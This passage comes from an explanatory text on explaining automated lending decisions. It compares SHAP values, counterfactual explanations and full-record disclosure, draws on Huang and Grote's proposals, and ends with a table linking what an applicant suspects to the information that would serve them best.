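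Changing only the suspect input and running the system again is a more direct test for discrimination than looking at that input's SHAP value, though it won't detect discrimination through proxies such as postcodes.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have altered the outcome. One such explanation for the refused applicant at the invented lender with three inputs is "we would have approved you if your card utilization had been low". Another, equally true, is based on the delinquency instead. Neither includes her recent inquiries, even though they have a positive SHAP value.

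Counterfactuals are easier to understand than SHAP values and take the cutoff into account. Their main weakness is that a single refusal can have many counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which to give. Software usually looks for the one with the smallest change, but there is no agreed way to compare a year of work experience with a £1,000 increase in income.

The best counterfactual also depends on what the person wants to do. If she wants recourse, she needs to know about things she can change, such as her card balance. To contest a decision, she may need to know about things that should not have mattered, such as her sex or ethnicity, which she generally can't change. One counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. An operator also has little interest in helping people challenge its decisions, so it could give only the counterfactuals that suit it.

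Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote point out that a system might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. Testing race, sex and both together takes three counterfactuals, and testing every combination of five yes-or-no characteristics takes 31.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Many people won't know which questions to ask, so Huang and Grote also suggest providing caseworkers who know the system and can help. They leave open how much it would be reasonable to spend on this.

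For many complaints, showing people their whole record is simpler than giving them a counterfactual and works better. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. The whole record would show her the error directly, whereas a counterfactual or a short list of SHAP reasons would reveal it only if it happened to mention that ratio.

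| What the person suspects or wants | Most useful information | Would a short list of SHAP reasons be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the data | All recorded inputs with their sources, and a new run with corrected values | Only if the wrong item is on the list |
| An improper factor | New runs that change that factor, alone and with others | No |
| A relevant fact that the model ignored | A way to submit it to someone who can change the decision | No |
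| An arbitrary result | The decisions of equally good models | No |
| Approval next time | Counterfactuals limited to changes she can make | It may give her some ideas |

The information in the first row is the cheapest for lenders to provide, because they already hold the inputs for each decision. The FCA experiment also suggests people would use it well, since more than nine in ten participants challenged the decision when the data in the explanation didn't match the applicant's profile.
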